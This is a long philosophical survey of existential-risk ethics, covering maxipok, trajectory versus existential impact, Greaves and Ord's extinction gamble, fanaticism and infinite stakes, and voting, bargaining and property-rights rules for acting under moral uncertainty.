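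Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a short period of danger unconvincing. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But some countries already contain 5 per cent of the world's population, so acting for everyone would give them at most 20 times as many people to protect. Thorstad thinks the necessary fall in risk is much larger than this could produce. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer and value extra consumption less. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI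 could end the danger, for example by putting one authority in charge of managing every other risk. This is a large omission because many people who expect lasting safety expect AI to provide it.

Thorstad's critics replied in 2025 that lasting safety does not have to be likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is possible and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that humanity will reach it after surviving this century. Surviving this century then gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ × 0.01, or 1 million lives, so the 50 lives from Thorstad's model make no practical difference. Lasting safety would add no more than those 50 lives only if its probability were about 1 in 2 million or lower. Doubts about the arguments of Ord and Aschenbrenner do not justify a probability that low.

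The reply succeeds for anyone who maximises expected value, but it makes nearly the whole case for reducing risk depend on a possibility that may be quite unlikely. Someone who refuses to base decisions on small chances of enormous gains will not accept it. The reply also changes which projects look best. If nearly all the value lies in futures that become permanently safe, raising the chance of reaching lasting safety from 1 to 1.1 per cent increases the future's expected value by 10 per cent, while lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent increases it by only 1.25 per cent.

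Maxipok can guide choices only if there is some chance of lasting safety. If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 20 per cent per century, the probability of avoiding one for a billion years is practically zero whatever anyone does, so the rule gives almost no basis for choosing between actions.

### Safer futures and better futures

The easiest way to make humanity safe for good might also make its future worse. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi accept that effects on the far future can matter more than anything else, but deny that reducing existential risk is the only important way to improve it. They compare an action with a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. P₀ and P₁ are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline and the action, and K₀ and K₁ are the expected values of the future if humanity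 avoids one. With the value of a catastrophic future set at zero, the action changes expected value by:

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part of this sum existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second part is trajectory impact, the effect on how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Only existential impact counts under maxipok.

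Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without such a government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 if the government is rejected and 0.95 if it is accepted. Accepting it has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04, but following maxipok would still mean accepting it because that maximises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

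The result depends on the danger passing after a century. Suppose instead that the 1 per cent risk from terrorists recurred every century and the world government always prevented it. Other causes add a risk of 0.1 per cent per century either way. By Thorstad's formula, the future is worth about 90v without the government and 0.95 × 999v, or about 949v, with it, so the government is much better. Maxipok gives the right answer here, but only because the gain in safety outweighs the 5 per cent loss in value, which the rule leaves out.

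A loss like that could never matter if every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and add that no action can move the future to somewhere between the two groups. K would then hardly vary, and trajectory impact would be negligible. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

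Dichotomy might hold if, as Bostrom suggests, many civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. Nothing obvious would force his society towards the best path, and a freer society isn't guaranteed to reach it either.

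Another possibility is that value has an upper limit. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people seems nearly as good as a world could be, so perhaps most futures without a catastrophe would come near the limit. But the badness of suffering does not seem to have such a limit, since a hell with ten times as many inhabitants seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously in value, and preventing some of the suffering in them could matter more than preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi add that, on this view, even a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

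MacAskill and Assadi take more seriously the idea that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. In that case, a civilisation that missed the best use would be nearly worthless by comparison. Some people report moments of joy for which they would give up years of ordinary life. But few would exchange ten years as good as their best experiences for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years with no net happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the idea. They argue that Dichotomy could fail even if it is right, because different groups could divide up the stars and only some of them might pursue the best use. The value of the future would then depend on how much the groups pursuing it controlled.

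Defenders of maxipok can answer the argument about divided resources by saying that if thousands of independent groups settled space, their successes and failures would largely average out, and nobody now alive could do much to change the average. Getting humanity safely to the point of division would then matter most. This answer is much weaker if only two or three powers divide the resources, because changing the values or share of one would change the value of the whole.

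Maxipok could also be right if the effects of everything except existential catastrophe eventually faded. Dictatorships and world wars have ended, and future ones might too. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could change this, because an AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly and check later versions against the original. Settled star systems might also be so easy to defend that their first owners would keep them indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi consider some permanent lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. An AI that keeps learning might come to interpret its instructions differently, so exact copying does not guarantee permanence, but their argument requires only a reasonable chance of it.

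### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom presented maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one bad recommendation does not refute it. Its defenders made this point in reply to MacAskill and Assadi, who argue against the much stronger claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. One can reject that claim and still think that people who follow maxipok will usually choose better than those who follow some other simple rule.

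MacAskill and Assadi suggest instead avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. This requires people to agree on what counts as an improvement. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should last forever. MacAskill and Assadi propose some measures that partly avoid this problem, such as treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. People with very different values could support these as ways to keep their options open.

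Some defenders also think maxipok already covers most lock-ins, because a permanent mistake would usually leave the future with less than a tenth of the value it could have had, and so would count as an existential catastrophe. Whether most mistakes would be that bad is very uncertain, and the cut-off is also a problem. If any future below 10 per cent of humanity's potential counts as a catastrophe, maxipok ranks a guaranteed future at 11 per cent above a 99 per cent chance of reaching the full potential with a 1 per cent chance of extinction, even though the expected values are 0.11 and 0.99 respectively.

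The rule is a sound shortcut when the safer option raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by enough to make up for any loss in the future's value. Raising that chance from 99 to 100 per cent can make up for a loss of at most 1 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent can make up for about 11 per cent. Tracking asteroids easily passes this test because it leaves institutions and values as they are. Building the means to deflect them may not be safe, since, as *High risk, low reward* notes, people could also send asteroids towards Earth, but the rule accounts for that danger because it affects the probability of catastrophe. The rule is a poor guide to founding a world government or deciding who controls advanced AI, because those choices could change the value of every later century by more than they change the chance of reaching it.

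## Greaves and Ord's extinction gamble: expected value across moral theories

The argument for maxipok relies on the Total View, which many people reject. Greaves and Ord asked in 2017 what someone should do if she thinks the Total View is probably false but can't rule it out. In their main case, she chooses between two policies, Risky and Safe. Risky makes everyone now alive slightly better off but slightly raises the chance of extinction in the near future, while Safe does neither. For simplicity, extinction here means only that no later generation exists, so nobody now alive dies early.

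If she maximises expected choiceworthiness and has any credence above zero in the Total View, however small, she should choose Safe whenever the possible future population is large enough. Greaves and Ord say that the Total View then overpowers its rivals, meaning that it determines the result despite her low credence in it because far more is at stake according to it.

### Why the Total View's stake keeps growing

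The rivals include the Average View, two person-affecting views and two compromises between the Total and Average Views. In the table, n is the number of people who ever live and a is their average lifetime well-being.

| View | Value of an outcome | How the stake changes as the possible future population grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | a × n | Grows without limit |
| Average | a | Stays below a fixed limit |
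| Variable value, version 1 | a × g(n) | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Variable value, version 2 | f(a) × g(n) | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Presentist | Total well-being of past and present people | Does not change |
| Necessitarian | Total well-being of people who exist under every option | Does not change |

The variable-value views, which come from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, resemble the Total View when the population is small and the Average View when it is large. The function g rises with the number of people, but by less and less, and never passes a ceiling. (In version 2, f also rises by less and less as average well-being increases.) Suppose g(n) = n/(n + 100 billion). On version 1, increasing the population from 100 billion to a trillion at the same average well-being makes an outcome about 80 per cent better, but any further increase adds at most another 10 per cent.

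The Average View may not favour Risky at all. Greaves and Ord assume that later people will be better off than people so far, so their existence would raise the average and extinction would lower it. If people so far averaged 50 and later people would average 40, an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would raise the expected average, but by at most 0.0001 points, no matter how many people extinction prevented from existing.

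That leaves the person-affecting views as the main support for Risky. On both, Risky's advantage is the benefit to people now alive, which is the same whether extinction would prevent a billion lives or a trillion. To avoid being overpowered, a view would have to favour Risky by an amount that grew without limit as the threatened population grew. A "Reverse Total View", on which more total well-being makes an outcome worse, would meet this condition, but nobody holds it.

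The same reasoning gives an odd result when the choice is whether to add one person. Suppose her well-being would be 20 and everyone else averages 50. On the Total View, adding her improves the outcome by 20 whatever the population size. On the Average View, adding her makes the outcome worse by about 2.7 if there are ten other people, but by only 0.00003 if there are a million. Someone with credence in both views should therefore be more willing to add people to a large population than to a small one. Hurka's views start from the opposite intuition, that adding people with below-average lives is good when the population is small and bad when it is large.

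### One per cent is enough

Greaves and Ord put numbers into the gamble. They assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people per century who each live for 100 years. The present generation can lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being. Safe is now the policy of making this sacrifice. Counting in whole lifetimes of well-being:

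- future lives: 10,000 centuries × 7 billion = 70 trillion
- expected gain from Safe: 70 trillion ÷ 100,000 = 700 million
- cost of Safe: 7 billion × 0.001 = 7 million

Risky is better by 7 million lifetimes on a person-affecting view, but Safe is better by 693 million, or 99 times as much, on the Total View. Safe therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness if her credence in the Total View is more than 1/99 of her credence in person-affecting views. If these are the only views she takes seriously, she needs a credence of more than 1 per cent in the Total View.

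With only these two views, the threshold has a simple formula:

credence needed = c ÷ (N × d)

Here c is the share of lifetime well-being that people give up, N is the expected number of future generations as large as the present one, and d is the reduction in extinction risk. The original numbers give 0.001 ÷ (10,000 × 0.00001) = 0.01. In the next table, only the expected length of the future changes.

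| Expected future | Credence in the Total View needed for Safe |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | None is enough, since the Total View is itself indifferent |
| 100,000 years | 10% |
| 1 million years | 1% |
| 10 million years | 0.1% |

Greaves and Ord consider a million years a very conservative estimate of how long humanity might last. The average mammal species lasts one to two million years, and the Sun will not dry out the Earth for about a billion. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years adds a million years to the expected duration. But at a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, Thorstad's simplest model makes the future worth only 4 centuries, and the Total View would then favour Risky. The break-even point is 100 centuries, or a constant risk of about 1 per cent per century. The Total View therefore overpowers rival theories only if there is some chance that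 humanity will become much safer than many people who worry about extinction think it is now. The rate of pure time preference must also be zero or very close to it.

The difference in stakes is even larger for space settlement. Suppose people could settle 100,000 planets for an average of 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on each planet and half the quality of life. If the present generation had to give up 10 per cent of its quality of life for a century to achieve this, about 100 million times as much would be at stake on the Total View as on a person-affecting view. With only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, the ratio would still be about 50 to 1, and a 2 per cent credence in the Total View would be enough for settlement to have the higher expected value.

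### Can anyone compare the stakes?

The 1 per cent figure depends on the assumption that improving the life of someone now alive is equally important on both views. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, among others, deny that such intertheoretic comparisons are possible. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two reasons for doubt. First, nothing within a theory fixes how its units compare with another theory's. Second, theories may measure different things, such as welfare and respect for rights, with no rate of exchange between them.

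MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) answers with cases in which the comparison seems obvious. One case compares utilitarianism with a variant that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. The two theories differ only about Nixon, so saving anyone else's life must matter equally on both. Another compares common-sense morality with Peter Singer's view, which is close to it except that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. Giving plainly matters more on Singer's view, which is already an intertheoretic comparison.

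The Total View and a person-affecting view are like the Nixon pair because they differ only over whose lives count. Scepticism about comparing moral theories is therefore least convincing in the case that produces the 1 per cent threshold. It is more convincing in other cases, and MacAskill and Ord concede that there may be no plausible comparison between total and average utilitarianism.

The most natural way to compare theories is to match them on the content they share, but this method has limited use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty also does. She can give welfare the same value either way, but utilitarianism and Kantian ethics have no similar overlap. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the right way to compare theories depends on the values they assign and on other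 parts of their content, including the metaethical claims that underlie those values.

Some philosophers instead suppose that every theory ranks options on a universal scale of moral importance. Two versions of a person-affecting view could then agree about every choice, even though everything matters 99 times as much on one of them. If a decision-maker gave that version all her credence in person-affecting views, the threshold in the extinction gamble would be 50 per cent. It is hard to see what evidence could support one version over the other. A subjectivist would say that no evidence is needed, because each person must settle on some comparison between theories and many are reasonable. But then reasonable people with the same credences and forecasts could disagree about whether to choose Safe.

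### Giving every theory an equal say

Structural methods ignore what the theories are about and use only the pattern of their values. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed setting the difference in value between the best and worst available options equal for every theory. In the extinction gamble, Safe would then beat Risky by 1 on the Total View and lose by 1 on the person-affecting view, so Safe would win overall only if credence in the Total View were above 50 per cent. This raises the threshold from 1 per cent to 50 without any change in the forecasts or in either view, and the threshold would stay at 50 even if humanity could expect to last a billion years.

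This result is also fragile. Suppose that under an austere third policy, people give up 10 per cent of their lifetime well-being and lower the risk by 2 in 100,000. The table gives values relative to Risky, in units of 7 million lifetimes.

| | Person-affecting view | Total View |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | −1 | +99 |
| Austere | −100 | +100 |

The range is now 100 on both views, so no rescaling is needed and the threshold between Risky and Safe falls back to 1 per cent. Someone with 10 per cent credence in the Total View would choose Risky when there were two options and Safe when there were three. She would choose the austere policy only if her credence in the Total View were above 99 per cent. Other philosophers prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their mean, but the thresholds in this example are the same. According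 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lockhart's method can lead people to make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory they find credible.

Normalising over all possible options, rather than only the available ones, would make the comparison stable. But the Total View has no best possible outcome, so it has no range to equalise. Normalising by variance requires weighting all possible options, and the result depends on the weights. Greaves and Ord conclude that overpowering can still occur under some structural methods, but they do not predict whether it would in realistic cases.

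Even a stable version of normalisation would have trouble with cases where much more is at stake on one theory. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) imagines someone with equal credence in Singer's view and in Dudeism, a mock religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalisation gives the two equal influence over how she spends her time and money. But if Singer is right, people die when she takes it easy, while if Dudeism is right, she only misses some evenings of bowling when she helps people. For the extinction gamble, matching the theories on shared content is much easier to defend than giving them equal influence.

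### Critical levels

The Total View is one member of a family of critical-level views. On these views, adding a person improves an outcome only if her lifetime well-being is above a critical level α, so the value of an outcome is (a − α) × n. The Total View has a critical level of zero. Stakes grow without limit throughout the family, and Greaves and Ord note that credence spread over several members has the same effect as credence in a single view with an averaged critical level. For 40 per cent credence in the Total View and 10 per cent in a view with level α:

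0.4 × a × n + 0.1 × (a − α) × n = 0.5 × (a − α/5) × n

The result is the same as 50 per cent credence in a view with a critical level of α/5.

Suppose people now alive have a lifetime well-being of 100 and α is 50. The effective critical level is then 10, and each later person with a well-being of 100 adds 90 instead of 100. This hardly affects the extinction gamble. But if the credences were 10 per cent in the Total View and 40 per cent in the other, the effective level would be 40. If later people also had a well-being of only 30, each would count as a loss of 10 even though their lives were worth living. Risky would then win, and a larger future population would strengthen the case for accepting the extinction risk. Greaves and Ord expect the verdict for Safe to survive, because they think it reasonable to suppose that later people's well-being will be above any plausible average of critical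 levels.

### Insurance or mugging?

A decision rule is fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can determine its recommendations. Baker gives an example with a moderate theory and an extreme one.

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Extreme theory (credence 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 |

Option A has an expected choiceworthiness of about 10 and option B of about 15, so the rule requires B even though the person is 99.999 per cent sure that A is better. Nick Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging case raises the same difficulty without moral uncertainty. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any amount of utility you name. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance he isn't, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet maximise expected utility.

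Greaves and Ord agree that this is the wrong answer, and that a tiny credence in the view that it is good to set cats on fire should not determine how anyone acts. But they point out that people are right to insure their homes against events with a probability well under 1 per cent, and they think the extinction gamble is more like home insurance. A sizeable minority of specialists accept the Total View, and every alternative also has serious problems, so credence in it or another critical-level view should probably be at least 1 per cent. Safe is also not a repugnant choice, since most people believe that extinction would be very bad.

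This defence works against the charge that the theory is too improbable to matter. But at a credence of 1 per cent in the Total View, the chance that the theory is true and the sacrifice prevents extinction is only 1 in 10 million. If the expected million years came entirely from a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion, the chance that the theory is true and the large gain occurs would be 1 in 10 billion, which is less likely than anything households insure against. Most of this improbability is empirical and would remain for someone certain of the Total View, so it casts more doubt on the expected value calculation as a whole than on the step that combines moral theories.

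Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another consequence of their approach. Derek Parfit showed that on the Total View, any population of very happy people is worse than some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness with any credence in critical-level views must act on a similar conclusion, that for any happy population, a large enough population with lives just above her effective critical level ranks higher. Greaves and Ord admit that this is close to Pascal's Mugging. They think it justifies changing the rule only for extremely small probabilities and extremely large stakes, though they don't consider it unreasonable to reject the rule altogether.

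### Infinite stakes

Some moral theories seem to involve infinite stakes. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, on which lying has a net value of +9.9, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which no good result can justify a lie. If this means that lying has a value of minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug has to let ten people die. Lowering his credence in absolutism to one in a trillion would make no difference.

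In practice the rule would give no answer. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the lives, and for any option there is probably some theory on which it is infinitely right. The sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined, so he can't rank his options. Jonas's ban on wagers would cause a similar problem if a violation counted as minus infinity, because on the strict reading every option with some extinction risk would get that value.

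Doug could avoid this by having zero credence in absolutism, but then nothing could change his mind. MacAskill and Ord think that is overconfident, given that philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have been absolutists. Using surreal numbers helps only a little. They include an infinite number ω for which ω − ω is 0 and half of ω is less than ω, so the options can be ranked again. But as Baker notes, any ordinary fraction of ω is still bigger than every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still outweigh all the others.

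Baker also considers choosing the option with the greatest difference between its chance of an infinitely good result and its chance of an infinitely bad one. This rule gives finite stakes no weight, so it ranks a tiny chance of infinite good, with a near certainty of vast suffering, above a guaranteed good that is enormous but finite.

MacAskill and Ord suggest two ways of handling absolutism. One is to treat it as a ranking of options with no amounts attached, which keeps infinity out of the sum but means that the expected choiceworthiness formula no longer applies. The other is to match absolutism and utilitarianism by assuming that telling a lie, rather than saving a life, is equally important on both. Saving lives would be only a tie-breaker on absolutism. On utilitarianism, saving ten people is worth 100 times as much as avoiding the lie, so if the lie counts as −1 on both theories,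 telling it has a net value of +99 on utilitarianism. Doug should lie provided that his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. The calculation is correct, but it relies on an improbable assumption to defeat an improbable theory, since MacAskill and Ord themselves find the original match more natural.

### Baker's case against the remedies

MacAskill and Ord's main defence is that fanaticism is a problem for expected utility theory in general. Someone deciding whether to go to church faces it too, if there is any chance of an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts should therefore solve it for uncertainty about morality. Baker doubts this and tests the leading candidate solutions.

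The simplest remedy is to insist that every moral theory has a maximum value. But having no maximum is part of the Total View. Bradley Monton argues that one more orphan's well-being matters just as much as the well-being of those already in the calculation. Capping the Total View replaces it with a different theory, and a decision-maker may still have some credence in the original.

She could instead apply the cap herself by converting every theory's values into utilities that level off. Baker uses the function U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to x when x is small and never passes 100, even if x is infinite. In the earlier example, the million becomes 100, option A scores about 10 and option B about 5, so the extreme theory no longer determines the result.

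But a cap also hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose option A is better by 100,000 on a theory with 49 per cent credence, and option B is better by 10,000 on a theory with 51 per cent credence. A's advantage is ten times as large, but the cap reduces both figures to roughly 100, so B wins. In the extinction gamble, the height of the cap largely determines the answer. If utility levels off at 700 million lifetimes, the credence needed for Safe is about 1.3 per cent. At 100 million lifetimes it is about 6.5 per cent, and at 7 million about 43 per cent. Any choice of cap therefore needs a better justification than that it avoids a verdict one dislikes.

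Baker adds that a person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a cap. If she weighs the capped and uncapped rules by how much is at stake on each, the uncapped rule prevails and the fanaticism returns. She could avoid this by holding that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they don't know which one it is. But critics of moral hedging say nearly the same about morality, so she would have to explain why this view is wrong for morality and right for decision theory.

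Risk aversion of the kind Lara Buchak describes gives the extreme theory less weight, but a large enough stake can offset this unless the weight is zero. Giving very small probabilities zero weight leads to other absurdities. For example, a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny would be valued the same as a guaranteed penny.

Another proposal is to ignore any possibility we know to be false. This seems right for the mugger, since we know he has no secret powers. But nobody knows that absolutism or the Total View is false. A universal scale also allows copies of every theory on which everything matters a million or a billion times as much. Baker points out that these copies support the same choices for the same reasons as the original, so we can't rule them out with the usual arguments about moral theories. Greaves and Ord would give such "hysterical" versions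 very low credence. That may not be enough, because the credence has to fall faster than the stakes rise. If it only halved each time the stakes doubled, every version would add as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total would have no limit.

Makins proposes a more radical change. The expected choiceworthiness formula would use the strength of the person's own desire for each option, supposing a given theory is true, instead of the value the theory assigns to that option. All the desires belong to one person, so they share a scale, and even a list of commandments without numbers can influence them. She also doesn't have to care 99 times as much because a theory implies that 99 times as much is at stake. If she would favour Safe only 10 times as strongly supposing the Total View is true as she would favour Risky supposing it is false, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about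 9 per cent.

This may be a good account of how a person can act consistently on what she cares about, which is all Makins claims for it. It is less useful for a government deciding how much extinction risk to permit. If officials suppose that 70 trillion future lives count fully and still care only 10 times as much about them as about a 0.1 per cent loss to people now alive, someone can reasonably ask why. Makins accepts that such desires may be open to moral criticism, but the formula takes them as given.

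One could also accept fanaticism. Baker thinks the most urgent research would then be to identify the least implausible high-stakes theories, and that this would soon lead out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism. He doesn't claim this refutes expected choiceworthiness, but it does count against the rule compared with rules that never add up values across theories, such as following the most credible theory or treating the choice as a bargain between theories.

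## A donor split between global health and future generations: favourite-theory, voting and bargaining rules

A banker plans to give most of her lifetime earnings to charity. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which global health is by far the best cause, and 40 per cent in a theory on which helping future generations by fighting climate change is far better. She knows exactly what each donation would achieve, and the two theories agree about everything else in her life. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* uses this case to compare rules for acting under moral uncertainty. Most of the rules that philosophers have proposed either reject the 60/40 split that many people would recommend or reach it only under special conditions.

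### Backing the most credible theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the theory in which one has the highest credence. Under this rule, the donor gives everything to global health, and would do so whether her credence in the health theory were 51 or 99 per cent. The rule doesn't require comparing stakes between theories, which appeals to philosophers who think such comparisons are arbitrary.

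The favourite-theory rule needs a way of counting theories. Suppose the donor learns that her health theory is two theories that differ only over a rare medical dilemma, and she gives each of them 30 per cent credence. The climate theory, with 40 per cent, is now her favourite, so all the money goes to climate change, although her opinion of the charities hasn't changed.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that on this test nearly everyone will have very little credence in their favourite theory. They imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she gives 1 per cent to each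 of 98 versions that occasionally disagree. Under My Favourite Theory, she must then follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions favour an equal distribution. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that if those versions clearly belong together, there must be a principled way of grouping theories, and the rule can adopt it. That may be true, but nobody can apply the rule with confidence until someone finds the principle.

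My Favourite Option avoids the problem by adding up the credence behind each option and choosing the one most likely to be right. Splitting a theory in two makes no difference, and the donor still gives everything to health. But neither rule allows hedging. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal or not at all. One option is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is a compromise that is slightly wrong either way. The compromise seems best, but both rules exclude it because it has no chance of being right.

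### Counting the stakes

Expected choiceworthiness allows hedging because it takes account of how wrong each option might be. Lloyd supposes that on each theory a dollar given to the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar given to the other. If the donor gives h per cent of her money to health, the donation is worth 5h + (100 − h), or 100 + 4h, on the health theory and 500 − 4h on the climate theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is:

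0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

This rises with h, so she should give everything to health. The calculation assumes that the same amount is at stake under each theory. If more than 1.5 times as much were at stake under the climate theory, she should give everything to climate change instead. At exactly 1.5 times, every split would be equally good.

Diminishing returns can make a split optimal, but not usually a 60/40 one. Suppose each theory assigns value only to its favoured cause, and the good a cause does grows with the square root of the money it receives. With equal stakes, the best split is about 69/31. Lloyd concludes that this rule produces a 60/40 split only by coincidence.

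### Voting and bargaining

In the moral parliament, developed by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Under majority voting, the health delegates would win every vote and have no reason to negotiate. Proportional-chances voting instead gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, like drawing one ballot at random. Without a deal, there is a 60 per cent chance that all the money goes to health and a 40 per cent chance that it all goes to climate change. Delegates who dislike risk would do better to agree on a 60/40 split beforehand.

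In Bostrom's original sketch, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives them a reason to compromise without requiring the donor to hold a lottery. If they fail to reach a deal, though, she gives everything to health.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a more exact form of negotiation, which uses a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. For each option, the donor works out how much better it is than the disagreement point on each theory, raises each gain to the power of her credence in that theory, and multiplies the results:

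(gain on the health theory)^0.6 × (gain on the climate theory)^0.4

She then chooses the option with the highest product. Suppose that failing to agree leads to the worst outcome on each theory, and that an option's value on each theory is proportional to the favoured cause's share of the money. The product is then h^0.6 × (100 − h)^0.4. This is highest at h = 60, where it is 51, compared with 50 for an even split and 0 if either cause gets everything, so the donor should split the money 60/40. Multiplying all the climate theory's values by a million would multiply every option's product by the same factor and leave the answer unchanged, so Nash bargaining requires no intertheoretic comparisons.

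The choice of disagreement point is harder to justify. Theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. The candidates they mention include the worst outcome on each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing. If doing nothing means that the money stays in the donor's account, which is worthless on both theories, she should again split it 60/40. But if she has a standing order that sends everything to health charities, the health bargainer can refuse any change, and all the money still goes to those charities.

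Attitudes to risk also affect the result. Suppose the climate theory is risk-neutral, but on the health theory the value of giving h per cent to health is √(h/100). If the disagreement point is a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving health all the money, the health bargainer would accept a guaranteed 36 per cent instead, since √0.36 = 0.6. Lloyd reports that health then ends up with only half. If disagreement means the worst outcome on each theory, the formula gives health about 43 per cent. It seems hard to justify giving a theory less of the donor's money because it is more cautious, and Lloyd sees no reason to do so.

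Nash bargaining also works only if every theory maximises expected utility, which excludes theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness.

### Giving each theory its own money

Lloyd instead imagines an agent for each theory, who owns a share of the donor's money equal to the donor's credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares or trade with each other, and the donor does whatever they would do. The health agent owns 60 per cent of the money and spends it on health, while the climate agent spends the other 40 per cent on climate change. Neither would gain by trading, so the donor splits the money 60/40 whatever the agents' attitudes to risk.

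Trade is useful when theories differ about which issues matter most. In one of Lloyd's examples, someone with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend now and another 100 later. Project D is available only now, project F only later, and project E at both times.

| Value of one unit spent on | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Project D (now) | 10 | 1 |
| Project E (now or later) | 2 | 2 |
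| Project F (later) | 1 | 10 |

If the agents spend their halves separately, they buy 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which together are worth 750 on each theory. But if the agent for theory 2 buys D now in return for the other agent buying F later, their purchases are worth 1,100 on each.

Often many prices would benefit both agents, so Lloyd needs a rule for choosing between them. He considers only deals that are at least as good for every agent as no deal, and that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Each agent ranks these deals. Lloyd then compares the lowest rank each deal receives from any agent, and chooses the deal for which that rank is highest. When two agents are negotiating only over a price, this usually means meeting halfway. The method uses only rankings, so it also works for theories that do not maximise expected utility.

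If the person changes her mind between the two purchases, an earlier deal may commit her to acting on a theory she no longer believes. Lloyd's solution is to rework the deals as if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

The size of the stakes has no direct effect on a theory's share. If the donor moved her 40 per cent credence to a version of the climate theory on which everything mattered a hundred times as much, she would still split the money 60/40. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks stakes can never be compared across theories, even between two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count. He says saving a human life could just as well matter less on the form that includes animals, because human welfare is no longer the only thing that counts. This is hard to believe, since discovering that animals matter would not give anyone a reason to care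 less about saving a child.

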